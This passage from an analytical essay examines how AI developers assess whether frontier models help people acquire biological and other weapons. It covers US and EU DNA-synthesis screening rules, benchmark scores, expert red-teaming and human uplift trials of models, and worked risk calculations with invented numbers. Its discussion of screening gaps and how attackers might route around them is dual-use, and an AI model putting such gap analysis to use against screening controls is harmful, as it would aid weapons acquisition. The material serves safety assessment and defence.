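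The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the policy's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* People and institutions with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be eligible, a supplier must screen all orders above a minimum length with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

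The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The 2024 rules covered their sale. The new rules also require the machines to block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test suppliers and screening tools instead of relying on companies' own statements that they comply. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

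These requirements are much stronger than before, but they apply only to those who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. For an assessor, this limit is more serious than that figure suggests, because the groups in threat scenarios are not applying for federal grants. The policy affects them only if suppliers decide to screen every customer. NTI thinks suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to bear the cost.

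Biosecurity experts gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA a qualified welcome, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a China Science Daily article. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but not to those already in use, and described screening as only one of many defences.

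Congress could extend the duty to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, which Mehta and Hopkins describe as the first bipartisan bill to require the private sector to screen. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term. Bills that have not passed when the current term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

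Some of the companies the law would regulate support it. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a general requirement would help responsible firms, because competitors that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. Mehta and Hopkins agree that the size of the market gives the United States influence abroad, but warn that strict rules could favour large suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply.

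The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. It was still a proposal in October 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house was debating it (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Businesses might not have to comply at once, since EU laws often allow time to prepare.

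The UK government published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. It covers checks on both orders and buyers, but it is voluntary and has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

### How much screening can stop

Screening coverage is difficult to measure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. This probably understates coverage, because some suppliers may screen without announcing it. Mehta and Hopkins also report that the major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent, so the share of orders screened is likely higher than the share of suppliers that screen.

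Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of purchases, and that American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, since foreign suppliers would also have to comply to sell in the US. But putting half of the world's orders under strict rules might not halve the chance that a determined group gets its order filled, because such a group has a reason to avoid suppliers that check.

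Screening also has to work where companies use it. Independent tests have found gaps.

Reporting can make imperfect screening considerably more useful. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen, their checks never fail, and a group at stage B picks a supplier at random. The group has a 20 per cent chance of getting its order. If refusals have no consequences and the group can make three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 20 per cent. The new American duty to report flagged orders could therefore matter as much as the screening, provided someone investigates the reports.

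The random choice in this example matters because a group that knew which suppliers did not screen would do much better. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on pandemic prevention, wants policies to keep would-be attackers uncertain about which suppliers these are. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists this among Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, along with getting more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers. Sentinel Bio also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. People who work on the problem professionally evidently do not think the industry has reached these levels yet.

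Leading AI developers also want the barrier strengthened. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The letter does not assess how well current screening works. But a company whose chief executive has asked Congress to close the gaps would find it awkward to lower a model's rating by arguing that screening already blocks the pathway.

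### What an assessor may assume

Only the fissile material barrier is strong enough to treat as blocking by default, and only for non-state groups. An assessor would need specific evidence about the pathway and the group to treat any of the other barriers as blocking. The table gives reasonable starting points for late 2026.

| Case | Starting assumption | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
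| Nuclear, non-state group | The group cannot get fissile material | A major theft, a state losing control of its stocks, or a much easier way to produce the material |
| Nuclear, state | None; it depends on the facilities and material the state has | Inspectors' findings or government intelligence about that state |
| Radiological | Controls make acquisition harder but do not block it | Hospitals and industry replacing the most dangerous sources, or a rise in thefts |
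| Chemical | Controls hinder small groups but may not stop one with money and skill | Confirmation that sellers of the relevant inputs must check buyers, or the lapse of such a rule |
| Biological | Screening stops some attempts, but nobody has shown that it blocks the pathway | Universal rules in force and good results in independent tests, or new technology that avoids the need to order DNA |

The nuclear assumption still needs regular checking because it depends on a few governments continuing to guard their stocks. A developer cannot inspect those stocks, but it can ask the relevant agencies whether anything has changed. The assumption covers only materials, so the assessor also has to test whether the model helps anyone get them.

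For biology, an assessor should count only rules already in effect. The new American policy does not apply in full until October 2027, and the European law may take longer. A company should not lower a model's rating in anticipation of them. If it publishes the model's weights, it also has to allow for the chance that a later administration will revise the American policy.

Better evidence will probably have to come from confidential sources, because publishing a list of suppliers that failed a test would help the people screening is meant to stop. NIST or another testing body could tell developers, under suitable restrictions, what proportion of test orders suppliers caught and how that figure is changing. Without such results, a developer knows what the rules require of suppliers but not how often a dangerous order gets through.

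## Testing whether the model lowers the remaining barriers

A control that works today may not work against people who have the new model, so developers have to test the model to find out. They have four main ways of doing so, which the table lists from least to most realistic.

| Evidence | What happens | Barriers it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and troubleshooting tests | The model answers set questions about science and failed experiments | Explicit knowledge, and know-how that people can put into words | Whether a beginner could use the answers; all physical barriers |
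| Expert red-teaming | Specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge its help | Access to specialist advice, at any stage the experts explore | How a beginner would fare with the same model; all physical barriers |
| Trials of written plans | People with and without the model write plans, and experts grade them | Planning, sometimes including how to get the inputs | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
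| Laboratory trials | People with and without the model attempt harmless versions of the real work | Hands-on skill | Getting the materials, equipment and premises, which the organizers supply |

None of these evaluations, as developers have run them so far, tests whether anyone can get the controlled input at stage B. Trials of written plans come closest, because the plan may have to cover how to get that input.

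Like Meta's early tests, most of the tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 are meant to rule a danger out. To show that the model has crossed a threshold, the company typically needs trials with people, which are much harder to run.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), created by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions describe practical problems in virology experiments, and the model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect one. Experts averaged 22.1 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most other multiple-choice biology tests. Epoch AI considers the VCT much more informative because its questions target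 tacit knowledge that would matter in a laboratory.

A test can't help rule out danger once every new model beats the experts. Anthropic considered the VCT saturated in this sense in May 2025, since even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the expert average. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks across such benchmarks no longer provide much information, although a group of difficult ones still separates newer models from older ones.

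The scores in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) illustrate the problem. Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents to reason for longer. The table shows its June 2026 results as percentages.

| Test | What it covers | Muse Spark Contemplating | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology experiments | 51.9 | 49.7 |
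| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of work with high-priority pathogens | 60.9 | 55.7 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors that testers put into published protocols (attempted questions only) | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| WMDP, biology | Conceptual knowledge with possible harmful uses | 90.3 | 88.4 |

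Meta concluded that it could not rule out a High rating for the model without safeguards. The model scored more than twice the expert average on the VCT, so Meta could not argue that the model lacked the know-how a beginner would need. To rule out a substantial contribution to any threat scenario despite this score, Meta would have needed evidence that beginners could not use the model's answers or that another barrier would stop them, but the tests provide no such evidence.

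The assessment includes procurement only in a test of safeguards. Meta asked the model questions about chemical weapons, including some about procurement, and it refused 99.8 per cent of the time. This is good evidence about the refusals, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past them.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about another of Meta's models, acknowledges that the company's tests of knowledge and experimental design do not cover every capability that could help someone in practice.

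These tests are still worth running. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that they provide better evidence than reasoning from first principles, and are much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory trials. It also argues that they can help rule out capabilities, but this now applies mainly to weaker models. For the most capable models, a high score is mostly a reason to collect better evidence.

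### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can ask follow-up questions, notice when a plausible answer would fail in practice, and move from one stage to another. Red-teaming therefore covers more of the pathway than a fixed set of questions, but its results depend on the experts' judgement.

Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic over three days. They found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many actors. It also performed poorly in other key parts of the pathway. Stage-by-stage findings like these are more useful for the other-barrier check than a single score, because the assessor can compare them with the map of the pathway.

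In April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate Claude Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific, usable information that would save an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2. Only two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Most experts could work with the model towards a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps would still have required substantial outside expertise.

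Experts are poor substitutes for beginners in such an exercise. They know what to ask and can reject bad advice, so they may get more out of the model than a beginner. They may also underestimate its value to someone who knows much less. Several of the Mythos Preview experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. The exercise can't show which of these effects is larger.

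As models approach the maximum score on the automated tests, more of the rating depends on this kind of judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

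An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that most of the September conclusion depends on weaknesses the model showed in red-teaming, such as poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated advice. These barriers are inside the model, and the next version may not have them. If they disappear, the company will need a different argument or good evidence about barriers outside the model.

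### Trials of written plans

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and listed a controlled trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic. Amazon has since published its own trial of written plans.

Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days writing a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

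| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (±13) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (±11) | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% (±13) | 2.53 |

All the participants made critical errors, including those with the better model. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. It said written plans were much weaker evidence than real attempts, which also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. It still kept a limit similar to the one in its threat analysis, to be cautious.

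The model group could not have reached the upper threshold in this trial. The control group averaged 25 per cent, so even a perfect score in the model group would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two average scores, it could not have been reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. On these measures, the trial could therefore support a decision to rule the danger out, or fail to support one, but it could not have confirmed the danger.

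Even so, the improvement was large. Anthropic points out that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no significant difference between plans written with and without language models. Models' contribution to planning had evidently grown since then.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the acquisition trial with a later model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial with a different task, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, compared with 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in earlier rounds. These participants were more expert and their task was different, so a ratio below the earlier 2.53 does not show that the models had become less helpful.

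Anthropic gave a similar task to biologists using Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, whose users had an extra day. The best protocol contained two. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 when it wrote protocols by itself with additional tools.

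A group that followed any of these protocols exactly would have failed, so the better scores do not show that the barrier is gone. A group using a higher-scoring protocol would still have fewer mistakes to find and correct, which matters if it can learn from failed experiments. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol for this virus would be difficult for experts to carry out.

### Planning to obtain something and obtaining it

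Experts who grade a plan for stage B can judge whether it makes sense, but sellers, regulators and the police may still stop a group that acts on it. The model can improve the plan without changing how sellers, regulators or the police behave.

Suppose 100 groups want the input. With the internet alone, 20 of them write a workable plan for getting it, and with the model, 50 do. If one workable plan in ten succeeds, the model raises the number of groups that get the input from two to five. If the input requires a licence that none of the groups can get, none of them gets the input, with or without the model. A trial of written plans would produce the same scores whether or not the licence was required.

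The scores are still relevant to the materials barrier, since some groups may fail to get materials because they don't know what they need or ask for the wrong thing. The model can remove this part of the barrier, and a trial of written plans is a reasonable way to measure how much. An assessor should therefore record what the barrier consists of. If it is mainly a lack of knowledge, a large improvement in plans suggests that it has weakened. If it is a decision by someone who controls the material, the assessor needs evidence about how that person decides.

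Anthropic lists "acquisition bottlenecks", tacit knowledge and operational constraints among the factors that make it hard to infer real-world risk from a model's measured help. So although Anthropic has published more trials than any other developer, it doesn't claim to have measured the acquisition barrier.

### The randomized laboratory trial

The strongest public evidence on hands-on skill is the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 of 153 beginners to a control group with only internet access. The other 77 could also use mid-2025 models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

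The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together used harmless materials to model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core sequence. The organizers told participants what to achieve but not how to do it, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

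The main measure was completion of the core sequence. Four people in the model group completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the control group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

With only nine completions, an assessor can learn very little from this result about the size of the effect. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, they estimate that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.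 An assessor therefore cannot cite the trial as proof that the models gave no uplift.

The results for the individual tasks are more informative. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a larger and statistically significant difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

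To make better use of these partial results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that the true effect was positive at about 86 per cent. A threefold improvement therefore seems unlikely, but the interval includes both a doubling and a slight reduction.

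This estimate of 1.42 depends on assumptions about how the tasks and participants resemble one another, so it deserves less weight than the main result would have had if more people had finished. An assessor also should not multiply it across the pathway. Cubing it for three tasks gives almost 2.9, but the same statistical model estimated only 1.32 for the core sequence.

The trial also shows that test scores may be a poor predictor of how much a model helps in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on the VCT and ProtocolQA, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have recognized the mistakes. Participants who used the models more did not do better in the cell-growing task.

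For the other-barrier check, the failure rate matters as much as the comparison between groups. About 94 per cent of participants did not complete the core sequence, so hands-on skill was a serious barrier with or without AI. But five people without AI, about one in fifteen of that group, did complete it after starting with almost no experience. This makes it hard to describe hands-on skill as a blocking barrier, at least when someone else has provided the laboratory.

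An earlier pilot points to the same conclusion. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. The sample was far too small to measure the effect of AI, and the tasks were easy, but the result suggests that some skills considered tacit are easier to learn than people expect.

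The organizers removed the materials barrier by letting participants pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants did not have to buy anything or set up a laboratory. The model group submitted its first requests sooner than the control group but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. These results are some evidence about whether the model helps people identify the materials they need, but not about whether it helps people obtain them.

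Real conditions could be harder or easier than those in the trial. A secret group would have to find its own premises and supplies and connect all the steps. But it could divide the work among several people, take longer than eight weeks and study between sessions, none of which the trial allowed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

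### What agents change

All these trials treat the model as an adviser, but an agent can also act. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) defines agents as systems that combine a model's reasoning with planning, memory, outside tools and the ability to do complex work on their own. Some can browse the web, write to people and place orders, so they could take part in stage B instead of only explaining it.

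The published assessments mostly concern technical work. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents and found that they could begin to operate specialized biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Another RAND study, *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), as summarized by ThinkTankWeekly, tested eight agents on designing DNA, interacting with a machine that makes it, and writing laboratory protocols. Performance varied, but every agent produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts.

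Agents may also replace some hands-on skill. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked agents and human experts to write code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The nine experts averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two of the models scored perfectly in all ten runs. The experts' low average partly reflects programming mistakes, so it doesn't measure their laboratory skill.

The researchers then checked the result with a real robot and harmless DNA. An OpenAI model wrote the robot's instructions, and all three attempts succeeded. A person had set out the materials, told the model where they were, and passed on error messages until the code ran. The experiment shows that a model can direct a delicate procedure that a beginner might otherwise have to learn to do by hand. But the group would then need a robot, so using an agent can replace one barrier with another. Liu and colleagues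 acknowledge that their tasks do not cover every step of the pathway.

None of these studies measures whether an agent makes it easier to buy something that a seller or government controls. The effect probably depends on the type of control. An agent can take over searching, correspondence and forms, so it may considerably weaken a barrier made up of time and tedious work, but it can't give a group a genuine licence or a record of legitimate research.

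An agent could help more groups succeed even if the checks remain just as strict. Suppose 50 of 100 groups give up on stage B because of the paperwork, and checks stop 90 per cent of those that apply, so five groups get the input. If an agent handles the paperwork for all 100 and the checks still stop 90 per cent, ten groups get it. A study of the checks alone would show no change. Refused applications would also rise from 45 to 90, giving the authorities more chances to notice a group if sellers report refusals.

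Some controls depend on a person deciding whether a customer is genuine, so a model's ability to keep up a deception matters as well. Meta tests this ability as part of its cybersecurity assessment, using simulated conversations with a victim. Muse Spark Contemplating refused every request, so Meta learned nothing about what the model could do without safeguards. Assessors of chemical and biological risks should ask for the results of these deception tests, even when another team runs them.

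The rating of a chat system may not hold for an agent built on the same model. Meta limited its June assessment to a text chat in which users could not connect their own tools, because that was how it planned to release the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the software around an agent may enable help that the underlying model would restrict. A developer that later adds browsing or purchasing should therefore reassess stage B, even if the model is unchanged.

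Test results for agents also need more explanation than a score on a set of questions. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* points out that their meaning depends on design choices that researchers often leave implicit or document poorly. In the robot experiment, for example, the model did better with the real machine than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because the model didn't always check its own work in simulation, while a person kept giving it the errors from the real machine. An assessor who saw only the simulated score would have underestimated what the model could do with a little human help.

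A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can see the agent's attempts to use outside tools as well as the conversation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends logging these actions and looking for unusual patterns after release. Both the seller and the developer might then notice a suspicious purchase.

### The missing studies

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with models released that year. The human trials that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview involved only written work. No public trial with any model, old or new, appears to have tested whether people with AI obtain controlled materials more often than people without it.

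Laboratory trials are scarce mostly because they are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Results that take this long will usually cover an earlier generation of models, so developers need to start each trial before the previous one has finished.

A procurement trial is harder to justify, because researchers must not help anyone acquire dangerous materials. They could use a harmless product and ask people who run real purchasing controls to play the seller. One group of volunteers would have an AI agent and the other would not, and the researchers would compare how many requests the sellers approved for each group. The researchers would need permission from the relevant authorities and should publish only the overall result.

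Such a trial would compare approval rates with and without the agent, which no planning score can do. It would be imperfect, because sellers who know they are taking part in an exercise may be unusually alert, and volunteers with nothing to hide may behave differently from a group afraid of arrest. Until someone runs such a trial, an assessor who has good laboratory evidence about stage C should still mark stage B as unchecked for any agent that can contact sellers.

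## From remaining barriers to a decision, with worked numbers

A company has to decide what to do with a model even if nobody has measured how hard it is to get the input at stage B. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can show how much the decision depends on that barrier, though it won't settle the decision. The worked examples use simple, invented numbers and do not describe any real weapon or group.

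### The pathway calculation

Suppose a group's chances of success at the four stages are 0.5 for the background science (A), 0.1 for the controlled input (B), 0.02 for the laboratory work (C) and 0.5 for using the weapon (D). Its chance of completing the pathway is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The table shows how this chance changes with the AI model's help and with the strength of the barrier at B.

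| Case | B | C | Chance of completing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| The model helps at C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| The model helps at C, and B is almost impassable | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.000005 |
| The model helps at both B and C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

A partial barrier that leaves B at 0.1 caps the total at 0.1, because nine groups in ten still fail to get the input however much the model helps with other steps. The model multiplies the total by ten whether B is 0.1 or 0.0001, but the absolute increase is 0.0045 in the first case and 0.0000045 in the second. A company that reports only a tenfold uplift therefore hasn't shown whether the danger is serious or negligible.

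Help at stage B has the same proportional effect as help anywhere else. If the model doubles the chance of getting the input, from 0.1 to 0.2, it doubles the total again, to 0.01. The improvement at B might look minor beside the improvement at C, and no published trial would have detected it.

The figure for each stage has to be the chance of success for a group that has already completed the earlier stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product of these figures is then exact, even if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. Assessors go wrong when they take each stage's figure from a different set of people.

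### Why averages mislead

Suppose 100 actors want to complete a pathway on which only materials and production are difficult. Ninety are unskilled. The other ten are skilled and can also get materials much more easily, perhaps because they have a professional reason to order them.

| | 90 unskilled actors | 10 skilled actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the materials | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Chance of production without the model | 0.01 | 0.5 |
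| Chance of production with the model | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.018 | 2.5 |
| Expected successes with the model | 0.36 | 3 |

The model raises expected successes from 2.518 to 3.36, a factor of 1.33. An assessor who pooled all 100 actors would instead multiply the average chance of getting the materials, 0.068, by the average chance of production, which rises from 0.059 to 0.24. That gives 0.40 expected successes without the model and 1.63 with it, a factor of about 4.1. Pooling makes the pathway look much safer than it is and exaggerates how much the model changes it.

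It fails because skilled actors are also more likely to get the materials. Of the 100 actors, 6.8 are expected to get them, and five of those are skilled. Without the model, the chance of production is about 0.37 among these 6.8 actors, compared with 0.059 among all 100.

The model makes production 20 times as likely for the unskilled actors, but this adds only 0.34 expected successes because so few of them can get materials. The small improvement for the skilled actors adds 0.5. A laboratory trial with beginners would measure the 20-fold improvement but not the smaller one that does more harm. This comparison depends on the materials barrier. If the unskilled actors' chance of getting materials rose from 0.02 to 0.2, the model would add 3.42 expected successes among them, and they would become the main concern.

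The simplest remedy is to do the calculation separately for each kind of actor and add up the results, as in the table. Another remedy, which Murray and colleagues suggest, is to include the attacker's skill in the risk model as a shared cause of success at several stages. They acknowledge that their approach does not allow for more people attempting an attack as it becomes more likely to succeed.

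### Attempts, severity and doubt about the barrier

Expected harm also depends on how many groups try each year and how much harm each success would do. Suppose ten groups a year attempt the four-stage pathway, with B at 0.1, and each success would kill 5,000 people. The expected toll is 25 deaths a year without the model and 250 with it, so the model adds 225. Suppose too that the company will not release a model that adds more than 100 expected deaths a year.

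The table varies one input at a time over a range that experts consider plausible, leaving the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Expected deaths the model adds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 5 to 20 | 113 to 450 |
| Chance of getting the input (B) | 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 450 |
| Chance of completing C with the model | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 163 to 350 |
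| Deaths per success | 5,000 | 2,500 to 10,000 | 113 to 450 |

Only B can bring the result below 100, so the decision depends on B. The model stays within the limit if B is less than about 0.044. The assessor therefore doesn't need an exact probability. They can ask the people who run the controls whether more than about four groups in 100 could get the input, which is a much easier question to answer.

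Varying one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. With only five attempts a year and 2,500 deaths per success, the model would add about 56 expected deaths even with B at 0.1. The model may also change the number of attempts. If twice as many groups tried because the project now looked feasible, the model would add 475 expected deaths instead of 225.

An assessor must be more confident in the barrier when the potential harm is greater, so evidence that is sufficient for a limited attack may be far too weak for an epidemic. Suppose the experts agree that B is either 0.1 or 0.0001 but disagree about which. To keep the expected figure within the limit, the assessor would need to be about 56 per cent confident that B is 0.0001. If each success would kill 100,000 people, the assessor would need to be about 98 per cent confident.

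Annual averages can also make very different dangers look alike. The extra 225 deaths a year in this example come from roughly one additional attack every 22 years. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a highly capable model could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime losses, mostly from huge numbers of small crimes. They compare this total with the $1 billion that California law uses to define a catastrophic incident, but warn that the legal figure applies to a single incident. A company should check whether its own limit applies to one event or to a year's total.

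### Published risk models

Several researchers have replaced invented numbers like these with estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers one threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model divides people into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would still fail because someone caught or stopped them, and how many would try in a given year. Righetti also estimates the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths.

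Righetti then supposes that an AI system enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people produce satisfactory attack plans. The number of people capable of engineering a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, partly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members are less likely to try. As in the example of 100 actors, the people whom the model helps most are not the ones who cause most of the harm.

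The 1.0 per cent estimate has a 90 per cent interval from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the work and gave a median estimate of 0.6 per cent. They broadly agreed with Righetti on the size of the risk, but their intervals were also wide.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 model had already done that by April 2025, though most participants expected it to happen after 2030. On the experts' own reasoning,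 the higher figure therefore applied.

How researchers ask for these estimates matters a great deal. Murray and colleagues ask experts about one step of an attack rather than how dangerous a model is in general. They choose a test task and ask how likely a particular group would be to complete the step if that task were the hardest the model could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and may change them.

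A computer then repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from these ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This gives a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so it doesn't combine one expert's pessimism about stage B with another's optimism about stage C.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The results suggested that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of them. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. In the other-barrier check, experts who agree about B may likewise disagree widely about the number of attempts, which affects expected harm just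 as much.

This process is slow. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) says a typical three-round study takes three to four months, and that researchers can rarely reconvene the panel when the evidence changes. Both groups have therefore tried using language models as substitute experts. In the cyber study, the models' risk estimates were lower than the human experts' and expressed more certainty, especially for the most capable AI. Both errors are dangerous for someone deciding whether to trust a barrier, so assessors should check such estimates for B with people who know the controls before using them.

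### The objection of false precision

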